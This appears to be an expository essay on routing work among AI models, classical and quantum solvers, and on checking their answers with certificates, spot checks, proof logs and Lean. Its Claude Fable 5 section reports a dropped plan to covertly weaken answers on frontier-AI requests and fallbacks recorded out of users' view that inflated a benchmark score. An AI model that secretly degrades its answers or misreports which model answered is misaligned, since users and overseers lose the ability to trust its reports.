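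*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* points out that the savings shrink when the cheap model often fails. If the scorer rejected 80% of answers, the average cost would rise to 17. The scorer can also be expensive. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that one method's reported saving of up to 60% does not appear to include the cost of the scoring model.

### What routers achieve on benchmarks

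Chen and colleagues reported that FrugalGPT could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or improve on GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. On the HEADLINES benchmark, it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost.

Later studies compared many routers on the same data and found smaller gains. Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods on about 400,000 recorded results from 33 models. In one part of the study, which covered 13 leading models of 2025, GPT-5 was the most accurate model. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT had difficulty cutting costs without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, which users can't change. The savings were probably smaller partly because Li and colleagues left out datasets that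 are easy for current models, where a cheap model would often have been good enough.

The other part of the study used 20 small models of similar size, so a router could gain only by matching each query to the right model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random model for each query | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
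| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each query, whenever one exists | 91.6 |

The best router scored about 4 points higher than the best single model, out of a possible gain of 24. Its score is close to that of choosing one model per dataset, which suggests that it mostly learned to distinguish broad subjects such as mathematics and code. Another router, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, which is lower than the best single model.

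Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect router, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them, performed about as well as any other.

A perfect router is an unfair standard if some models are right only by luck. Lu and colleagues tested for luck on one benchmark by taking ten answers from each model and using the majority answer. The gap to a perfect router shrank by only about 7%, so luck explains little of it.

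Lu and colleagues think the main difficulty is predicting which model will be right on a particular query. Routers learn which models are strong in general, but this is a poor guide when only a few models, not always the strongest, have the right answer. On one benchmark, such queries were 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the gap. Thirteen times as much training data, larger text encoders and further training improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt before they choose. A cascade already uses the whole attempt, but FrugalGPT's weak results suggest that this helps only if the scorer can detect wrong answers.

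### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it included a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals reflect users' opinions, so they are unlikely to penalise wrong answers that look convincing.

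OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said that users no longer needed to choose the right model themselves. But the router that chose for them failed for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Presumably, hard questions were going to the fast model. Many users noticed that the answers were worse, but someone who got a single bad answer could not easily tell whether the router or the model was at fault.

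Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI then added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, and users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had produced an answer, as The Decoder reported. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model and gave them the fast model by default (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). According to OpenAI's help page, users of the later GPT-5.5 can turn off automatic switching, and ChatGPT may show no sign of reasoning if the router switches to the reasoning model but the reasoning is brief.

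### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a router that chooses a model by subject. Separate AI classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is meant to keep Fable 5's strongest abilities away from people who might misuse them. At launch, Anthropic said that it would tell users whenever a request was rerouted, and that rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

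The original system card, the technical document published with the model, also described a safeguard that users would not see (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). When a request concerned the development of leading AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) pointed out that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

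After protests from researchers, Anthropic dropped the hidden version. In the revised *System Card* (2026), these requests visibly fall back to an Opus model, like the others. Users who can see that a weaker model answered can take the question elsewhere. Under the hidden version, they would have had no reason to, and asking again to check the answer would probably have produced another weakened one.

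Anthropic's apps show users which model answered. The main interface for developers blocks the request by default and returns a reason. If developers opt in to automatic fallback, the response records the switch. Users have to trust the company's notices, since they have no independent proof of which model ran.

Independent testers found it easy to miss when Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switches in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions with fallback allowed, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the correct answers to roughly 38% of the questions under Fable 5's name.

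The routing rules also changed after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks, with the rest going to the newer Opus 5. The same question could therefore go to different models in different months.

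### AI agents that choose solvers

An *AI agent* is a language model that can act through other software, for instance by running code. Given a problem like the delivery company's, it formulates the problem, chooses a tool such as a classical solver, a simulator or a quantum service, runs it and reports the result in plain language. Shiraishi's server lets a language model launch quantum jobs. Because the agent both formulates the problem and chooses the solver, one misunderstanding can affect both steps.

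Language models often make mistakes when formulating the problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that pure coding errors account for only 21–31% of failures. Coding errors are easier to fix because the solver returns an error message and the model can try again. With a formulation error, the code runs normally but describes the wrong problem.

The survey's most extreme figures come from ReLoop (2026), which tested the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on compositional problems, roughly those built from several interacting parts. The solver found a feasible solution for 91.1% of the model's formulations, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. In about nine in ten cases, then, a user would have received a normal-looking answer to the wrong problem. Newer models may well do better, and scores are much higher on simple textbook problems.

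Measurements of how often agents choose the wrong tool are harder to find. *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) separately assesses whether the code runs, whether it finds the best value, and whether it finishes within 300 seconds. The time limit is meant to show whether the model chose a suitable method, but it is an indirect measure because a poor method can finish in time on a small problem and bad code can make a good method time out. It also can't show whether a quantum service was worth using.

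### A correct solution to the wrong problem

Suppose the delivery company's van holds 10 crates and four stops need 4 crates each. A single trip round all four stops is 30 km, but the van can't carry 16 crates, so the shortest workable plan uses two trips and covers 38 km. If the agent leaves out the capacity rule, the solver will return the 30 km trip and report it as optimal.

Every check the solver makes will pass, because the plan visits all the stops and no shorter plan satisfies the rules in the formulation. The solver may even supply a certificate that proves this, and a second solver would find no shorter plan either. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the company's rules unless the formulation allows exactly the same plans. When the formulation omits a rule, it allows every plan the company allows and some the company doesn't, so the solver's optimum is always at least as short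 as the true one. In this example, the solver's plan is 8 km shorter but breaks the missing rule.

Checking the plan against the original request exposes this mistake, because 16 crates don't fit in the van. If the plan had happened to respect the missing rule, it would also have been the best plan for the real problem. An invented rule is harder to catch. If the agent wrongly assumes that the van must be back by noon, the plan may meet all the company's real rules and still be longer than necessary. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes scoring formulations component by component. Missing parts lower recall and parts that don't belong lower precision, so these measures can separate the two mistakes. The scoring requires a correct formulation to compare with, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

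ReLoop's remedy works without one. It changes a number in the problem and checks whether the result changes. If the van's capacity drops from 10 crates to 5 and the best distance stays at 30 km, the capacity rule is probably missing. But if the van had room for 100 crates, halving its capacity would change nothing even in a correct formulation. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, the method raised the share of correct results for a Claude Opus model from 22.6% to 31.1%.

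Sending the problem to a quantum optimiser can remove one of the few remaining warnings. A classical solver can report that contradictory rules have no solution, but a quantum optimiser that takes the problem in QUBO form, where rules are only penalties, returns an answer anyway.

Someone who understands the original question therefore still needs to read the formulation. Haiqu's AgenticOS, a product for quantum research, divides the work this way. Sandle (2026) reports in *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* that it coordinates specialised AI agents but leaves human researchers in control of assumptions, validation and experimental decisions.

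## Counting the cost of checking when choosing a solver

Most routers don't count the time it takes to read a formulation or test the answer. Chundury and colleagues defined the best solver as the fastest, and AI routers mostly minimize the fee for a given average accuracy. Neither objective favors an answer that anyone can confirm over an equally fast or cheap one that nobody can.

Some cheap options skip the check. For example, some AI services store old answers and reuse one when a new query looks similar enough, bypassing every model and scorer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reports a test on near-duplicate queries whose underlying facts had changed, in which all 22 answers supplied from the store were wrong.

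*Hybrid Classical-Quantum Optimization for CVRPTW* (2026) describes software for planning delivery routes with load limits and time windows. A separate program checks that the vans visit each stop once, stay within their capacity and arrive on time, so the software never relies on a solver's own report that a plan is workable. In one case, a quantum-inspired solver found savings of up to 13.8 km for a single van, but only by breaking the rules. A router that compared only distances would have counted this as a success.

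### An illustrative formula

The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. It gives the expected cost of using solver *s* for one problem:

cost(*s*) = *r* + *k* + *e*·*d*·*R* + *e*·(1 − *d*)·*L*

Here *r* is the cost of running the solver and *k* the cost of checking its answer. The answer is wrong with probability *e*, and *d* is the chance that the check catches an error. A caught error costs *R*, the price of redoing the work. An undetected one costs *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. With *R* = 100, three solvers might compare as follows:

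| Solver | *r* | *k* | *e* | *d* | Expected cost | At *L* = 500 | At *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, full check | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Quantum, no check | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 10 + 0.05*L* | 35 | 510 |
| AI, partial check | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 24 + 0.02*L* | 34 | 224 |

A router that minimises running cost always picks the AI model. Once the cost of checking is included, the AI model is still the cheapest at *L* = 500, though only just, but at *L* = 10,000 it costs more than twice as much as the classical solver. The quantum solver is cheapest when *L* is below about 467, the AI model between 467 and 3,900, and the classical solver above that. Without the AI model, the switch from quantum to classical would come at *L* = 1,840.

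A check is worth adding when *e*·*d*·(*L* − *R*) is greater than *k*. At *L* = 10,000, a check that caught 90% of the quantum solver's errors would be worth up to about 445. But if the only available check is to recompute the answer classically at a cost of 100, the quantum total comes to 115, and the company would do better to use the classical solver from the start. When errors are expensive, a quantum solver therefore needs a check that costs much less than recomputing.

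The formula leaves out false alarms. The scorer in the earlier cascade example rejected about 19% of correct answers. At that rate, needless repeats would add about 15 to the AI model's cost, and the quantum solver would then have the lowest cost at *L* = 500.

Averages can also mislead. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes a hypothetical cheap model that is right on 99% of questions but wrong on the other 1%, which all concern a certain kind of drug interaction. Suppose an error on one of those questions causes a loss of 10,000 and an error on any other causes a loss of 100. Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives an expected loss of about 2 per question, but the true figure is 100 because every error falls on a high-loss question.

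Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a related sum for AI models. They add the model's fee to a price for each second of waiting, each error and each unanswered question. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models became the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. That threshold rose to $10 if waiting cost $10 a minute. A single large model often beat a cascade even when an error cost as little as $0.10, but a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B stayed ahead of the large model up to an error price of $10,000. Llama was comparatively weak on its own (a high *e*), but its uncertainty was a better guide to when it was wrong (a high *d*), which made up for the weakness.

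The loss *L* depends on who bears it. Zellinger and Thomson's worked example multiplies a typical malpractice payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives a cost of about $333 per wrong medical diagnosis. This estimates the cost to the doctor or insurer. The patient's loss could be far greater, and a router that used the lower figure would do too little checking.

### Why the error rate and the check's power are hard to measure

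Measuring *e* requires comparing a solver's answers with correct ones. Measuring *d* requires knowing which answers were wrong and counting how many of them the check caught. Both measurements are routine when a classical computer can recompute the answers. Otherwise, researchers usually extrapolate the values from smaller or artificial problems.

Experience with the system doesn't settle the matter. Leaving false alarms aside, an operator sees only the share of answers that the check rejects, which is *e* × *d*. For the AI model in the example this is 18%, but other values give the same product:

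| *e* | *d* | Answers rejected | Errors that get through | Cost at *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% | 2% | 224 |
| 0.36 | 0.5 | 18% | 18% | 1,824 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 72% | 7,224 |

The operator can't tell these cases apart until the losses occur. For the quantum solver with no check, the operator doesn't even have a rejection rate as evidence. If its true error rate were 2% instead of 5%, it would be cheaper than the AI model at every value of *L*.

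A check may also catch one kind of error reliably and miss another entirely. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives the example of a model that extracts details from an invoice. Software can confirm that every field is filled in, that the date is valid and that the total is a number, but still accept a wrong account number. A tester who measured *d* using only badly formatted answers would get a figure close to 1.

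Researchers who lack known correct answers to check against can build problems around a solution they have chosen in advance. Hellstern, Schacht and Zaefferer (2026) did this for some of their tests in *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers*. On their main set of 180 problems with 14 to 48 variables, the commercial exact solver Gurobi matched the best known answer every time and proved 176 of its answers optimal within ten minutes each.

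In some of the constructed problems, the best answer was originally a string of zeros, which a solver might reach too easily. Hellstern and colleagues therefore moved the answers to random strings. On ten such problems with 48 variables, Gurobi found only four of the best answers and proved none of them optimal. Parallel tempering, a classical search method that can't prove optimality, found all ten in every run of 60 seconds. A router should choose parallel tempering here if good answers are enough, but it has no good option within the time allowed if certificates are required. Hellstern and colleagues could count the failures only because they already knew the answers, and real problems may be harder or easier than constructed ones.

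### Routers that take quality into account

Several recent schedulers for quantum cloud services estimate the error rate before choosing a machine. *Qurator* (Pehlivanoglu, Kogge and colleagues, 2026) weighs fidelity against time in the queue. To estimate fidelity, it compiles the circuit for each candidate device, multiplies the success probabilities of all the gates and measurements, and lowers the result to account for the time the qubits have to hold their state. It then discards devices below a minimum fidelity set by the user and looks for a short queue among the rest.

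Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested Qurator in a simulation based on four months of real queue data. When demand was low, its fidelity stayed within 1% of the best available. With 5,000 or more quantum tasks, it cut queueing time by 30–75%, and the user could limit the resulting loss of fidelity.

The fidelity estimates have been tested less. On circuits of 2 to 10 qubits run on machines from six providers, they were within 0.05 of the measured success rate in 20 of 24 cases, and the largest error was 0.20. The circuits prepared GHZ states, so a correct run returns all zeros or all ones. The main test counted how often this happened, so a broken device that always returned zeros would have scored perfectly. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also measured the quantum state more fully on IBM machines, but left larger circuits to future work.

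Small mistakes in the estimated gate error rates matter more as circuits grow. If each gate fails 0.5% of the time, 100 gates all succeed with probability 61%. If each fails 0.6% of the time, the probability is 55%. With 1,000 gates, the probabilities are 0.67% and 0.24%, so the first is nearly three times the second.

In simulations for *QCOEM* (2026), changing the scheduler's priorities raised average fidelity from 0.491 to 0.505 but lengthened the average completion time from 7.49 to 8.58 seconds. If fidelity were the chance of a correct answer, the change would be worthwhile when avoiding one error justified more than about 78 seconds of extra waiting.

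*Adaptive Job Scheduling in Quantum Clouds Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four policies on simulated 127-qubit machines, using jobs too large for any one machine. The policy that always preferred the machines with the fewest errors had an average fidelity of 0.688 and took about 210,000 seconds. The policy trained to maximise fidelity took about 100,000 seconds, but its fidelity was only 0.621, the lowest of the four. It split jobs between machines in ways that needed too much communication.

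Routers for AI models often take predicted accuracy into account, as the score used by Lu and colleagues does. A router can give quality more weight by penalising any shortfall below a target, but a weak penalty may not change its choice. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example with a target of 0.950, where a model scoring 0.949 costs $0.0006 and one scoring 0.950 costs $0.015. A penalty of $2 per unit of quality adds only $0.002 to the cheaper model's cost, so the router still chooses it. A user who can't accept anything below the target needs a fixed minimum, like Qurator's.

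All these methods predict quality before the solver runs rather than checking the answer afterwards. *RouteAudit* (2026) comes closer to the problem of checking answers, since it deals with choosing among several verifiers on a limited budget. It also cites evidence that a verifier's scores can diverge from correctness, in which case running more checks may not reduce the loss.

*VeriRouter* (2026) checks the router instead of the answer. A dishonest routing service could charge for an expensive model and return a cheaper one's output. VeriRouter uses cryptographic proofs to show that the service chose a model using the data it had committed to. This helps a user who relies on a particular model's error rate, but a properly routed answer can still be wrong.

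### Must a useful answer be checkable?

If Babbush and colleagues are right that a result nobody can check is not useful, a router would never need to send a useful problem to a solver whose answers nobody can check. Their full argument has four steps:

1. Suppose someone can efficiently fake the output of a quantum computation. Either the fake changes how well the output performs in a way that somebody can efficiently detect, or it doesn't.
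2. If nobody can efficiently detect a change, faking the output is easier than building and running a quantum computer, so there is no reason to build one for this purpose.
3. If somebody can efficiently detect a change, the same test can verify the real output.
4. Useful computations must therefore be verifiable.

The second step treats a difference that nobody can efficiently detect as no difference. Suppose a simulation predicts that an alloy will last forty years inside a reactor, and no quicker test exists. A fake prediction would look just as good when the engineers chose the alloy, but the reactor might fail decades later. In the formula, *d* is close to zero when the engineers have to decide, while *L* is enormous, so faking is cheaper for whoever sells the prediction but not for whoever bears the loss.

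Answers that are expensive to check are a less serious problem. Menssen and colleagues point out that a slow check always exists in principle, because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computation given exponentially more resources. When a check is expensive but possible, the operator can run it on a random sample of answers. If each check costs 1,000, checking one answer in a hundred adds an average of 10 per answer. After 300 checks with no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that *e* is below about 1%. This is good evidence about the solver, but it leaves 99% of the answers unchecked.

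The third step has a similar gap. If genuine designs succeed 95% of the time and fake ones 50%, a hundred trials are easily enough to tell the two kinds apart, but they can't show whether the next design will work. Detecting fakes on average is easier than verifying a particular answer before anyone acts on it.

Babbush and colleagues offer their conditions as "guiding principles", not as an absolute test. Their argument works well for its main purpose, helping researchers decide which quantum algorithms to pursue. It is less useful for a router, whose choice depends on whether the answer can be checked before it is used and what resources the check will take.

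For simulations of nature, Babbush and colleagues accept the weaker standard that a trusted quantum computer can verify the output. A result meets this standard if different quantum computers can reproduce it and it is a final answer, such as an estimated energy, rather than the random samples used to calculate it. They reason that a reproducible result is at least a prediction that an experiment could test. Random circuit sampling fails even this standard. Babbush and colleagues list 15 problems with a practically unlimited supply of cases on which they expect a large quantum speedup, and classify 12 as classically verifiable and 3 as verifiable only by a quantum computer. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) adopts much the same rule and accepts simulations that another quantum computation or an experiment can confirm.

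Both standards depend on a well-specified task with a clear measure of success. Menssen and colleagues warn that such tasks are easier to define for toy problems than for realistic work, where the quantum computation is likely to be one step among many, some possibly carried out by AI models. If an AI model picks a molecule for a quantum computer to simulate, a second quantum computer can check the molecule's energy, but not whether the molecule was the right one to study.

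## Checking an answer without redoing the computation

Programmers can make an answer easy to check, even if it takes a lot of computation to find, by writing a *certifying algorithm*, which returns a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program decides whether two colours are enough to colour the towns on a map so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring. If the answer is no, the certificate is a loop with an odd number of roads, because two colours can't alternate around such a loop. A user can easily check either certificate, and so can catch a wrong answer without knowing how the program works.

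### Factors as a witness

The simplest certificate is a *witness*, an object that proves the claim once the verifier has tested it. For example, a number's factors are a witness, which the verifier tests by multiplying them together. In September 2026 two people set records by factoring numbers from a challenge list that RSA Security published in 1991. Each number on the list is the product of two large secret primes, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on such products being hard to factor.

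On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". His only explanation of his method was a joke about paper and pencil. Peter Hall, in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke*, guessed that Lu had tried random primes without using AI. Hall also pointed out that anyone could confirm the result with a single division.

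The guess was wrong. Lu's later write-up shows that he used the general number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). The sieve looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For 8,051, the squares of 90 and 7 differ by 8,051 itself, so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. For RSA-260, Lu's software had to collect 13.85 billion partial results and combine them to build such a pair. AI coding agents helped him adapt an existing open-source program to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. The check had worked just as well before the method was known, because it doesn't depend on how the factors were found.

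Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the larger RSA-896 with Claude and idle GPUs (Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Claude adapted existing factoring software, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such attacks, attributes both records to faster engineering of the number field sieve, not to new mathematics.

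*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Multiplying the factors in full by the school method takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products, which a laptop finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. The table compares both records with the previous one, RSA-250, using the computing time given in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020). A year on a GPU and a year on one core of an ordinary processor are very different amounts of computation, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

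| Number | Digits | Work to find the factors | Single-digit products to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 (2020) | 250 | 2,700 core-years | 15,625 |
| RSA-260 (2026) | 260 | 13 GPU-years | 16,900 |
| RSA-896 (2026) | 270 | 30 GPU-years | 18,225 |

Multiplying the factors shows that they are correct but not that they are prime. A separate test, also fast, determines whether they are prime. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records that the larger factor of RSA-260 is prime.

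The same multiplication would check factors from a quantum computer, although *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's algorithm. In the illustrative cost formula, a witness like this makes *k* almost zero and *d* equal to 1. The loss *L* from an undetected error then drops out of the formula, so a router only has to compare the cost of running each solver and rerunning it after a failure.

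### A bound on the best possible answer

For an optimisation problem, a witness proves only that its own score is achievable. Proving that no other answer scores higher requires an *upper bound*, a number that no answer's score can exceed. If the witness's score equals the bound, the witness is optimal.

The ring of five towns, where alternating the colours gives a cut of 4, is small enough to work through. The Goemans–Williamson algorithm produces a bound while computing its own answer. It replaces each town's colour with an arrow of length 1. The cosine of the angle θ between two arrows replaces the product *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ, so a road between their towns contributes (1 − cos θ)/2.

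Any colouring can be drawn as arrows along a single line, with one direction for each colour, so the best arrangement of arrows scores at least as high as the best colouring. On the ring, neighbouring arrows are 144° apart in the best arrangement. Each road contributes (1 + 0.809)/2, or about 0.9045, and the five roads total about 4.52. A cut is a whole number, so it cannot exceed 4. The alternating colouring cuts 4 roads, so it is optimal.

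The verifier should check 4.52 with a certificate, because a solver that stopped before finding the best arrangement would report a number that was too low. When every *z*ᵢ is +1 or −1, a road contributes (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)²/4 to the cut. For any five numbers arranged in a ring, the squared differences between neighbours add up to at most 3.6181 times the sum of the numbers' squares. Here the sum of the squares is 5, so the cut is at most 3.6181 × 5/4, or about 4.52.

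The certificate is the multiplier 3.6181, and a computer can use a standard test on a five-by-five matrix to confirm that it is valid. Any valid multiplier below 4 would also put the bound below 5, so a small rounding error in the solver does no harm. Larger graphs need one multiplier for each node, but the test is the same.

The cut and the bound can also come from different machines. For example, a quantum processor could propose the cut while a classical program computes the bound. If the cut's value equaled the bound, the verifier would not have to trust either solver.

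On large graphs, the cut and the bound usually don't match. If the cut is 9,400 and the bound is 10,000, the cut is at least 94% as large as the best one, but the verifier can't tell whether a better cut exists or the bound is too loose. Exact solvers such as Gurobi narrow the gap by splitting the problem into cases and computing a bound for each. This can take far longer than finding the answer, as it did in the hardest tests by Hellstern and colleagues.

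### A random spot check

Some answers have no certificate, but a verifier can still test them using random numbers, with much less computation than it would take to recompute them. The standard example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

A solver receives two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and returns a table *C* that should be their product. Computing the product by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications, *n* for each of the *n*² entries. The verifier instead picks a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the resulting column, and compares the final column with *C* times *r*. If *AB* = *C*, the two columns always match.

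Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the solver returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

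The wrong table passes half the time, which is the worst case for a table of any size. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*. Switching the *j*th value of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row by a nonzero amount. Whatever the other values of *r* are, at most one of the two settings makes the mismatch zero, so each trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials reduce this bound to about one in a million.

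For *n* = 10,000, recomputing the product by the school method takes 10^12 multiplications. One trial needs three products of a table and a column, at 10^8 multiplications each. Twenty trials take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, so recomputing takes about 167 times as many.

The verifier must choose *r* after the solver has returned *C*, because a dishonest solver that knew *r* in advance could return a wrong table that always passes. Rounding also weakens the test, because the verifier has to accept near matches and can then miss small errors.

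Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a user can adapt this test to check a remote server's arithmetic. Passing the test would show only that the model ran correctly, not that its answer was good.

### A proof log

A *SAT solver* decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be made true by some choice of their values. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs and software, where a "no" often means that a fault is impossible. A "yes" is easy to check by putting the solver's values into the formula. For a "no", many solvers write a log of the facts they deduced, and a small separate program replays the log to check it.

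The ring of towns again makes a short example. Let *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* be true when the corresponding town is red. Each road gives two rules, or *clauses*: at least one of its two towns is red, and at least one is blue. The ten clauses together ask for a cut of 5. A solver could prove this impossible with a log of two lines:

1. Town *a* is not red.
2. Contradiction.

To check the first line, the small program assumes the opposite, that *a* is red. The clauses then force *b* to be blue, *c* red, *d* blue and *e* red. But a road joins *e* and *a*, so the assumption fails and the line is correct. For the second line, the program starts with *a* as blue, which forces *b* to be red, *c* blue, *d* red and *e* blue. The same road again joins two towns of the same colour, so no valid colouring exists.

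The replaying program never guesses. It accepts a line only when forced moves lead to a contradiction, so it doesn't matter how the solver produced it. A SAT solver may contain many thousands of lines of heavily optimised code, but the core of a checker can be short enough for one person to read, and researchers have proved some checkers correct.

Replaying a log can take about as long as the original search. The benefit is then that the user has to trust only a small program instead of a large one. Logs can also be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that nobody can split the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups without putting some *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² in the same group. The full log took up about 200 terabytes. Most theorists suspect that some formulas have no short proof that they have no solution.

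A quantum processor can't keep a log like this because measuring its state partway through would disturb the computation. Samples from quantum circuits therefore need other tests.

### What a proof kernel does

A *proof assistant* extends replayable proofs from true-or-false variables to almost all of mathematics. In Lean, for example, users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a finished proof. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, and bugs there shouldn't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel is sound.

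Lean treats a statement as a specification and a proof as an object that must meet it. For example, a proof that the square of any odd number 2*k* + 1 is odd has to supply a number *m* for which (2*k* + 1)² = 2*m* + 1. The choice *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k* works, and Lean's kernel confirms the algebra step by step. The kernel does the same check whether a person, a search program or an AI model suggested that value of *m*.

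### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out. For a complex number *s* with real part above 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of *s*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

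Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had released a Lean proof of similar size, with 13 million lines, for Fermat's Last Theorem. But mathematicians had accepted a human proof of that theorem decades before, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, so confidence in Alpöge's proof had to rest entirely on the check of the Lean code.

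Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from the day after the release, answers all four questions in the proof's favour.

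The statement comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit this one. It requires every complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, except *s* = −2(*n* + 1) for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

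In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 modules (files) of the proof without errors. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Dozens of other people compiled the code and produced the same exported proof.

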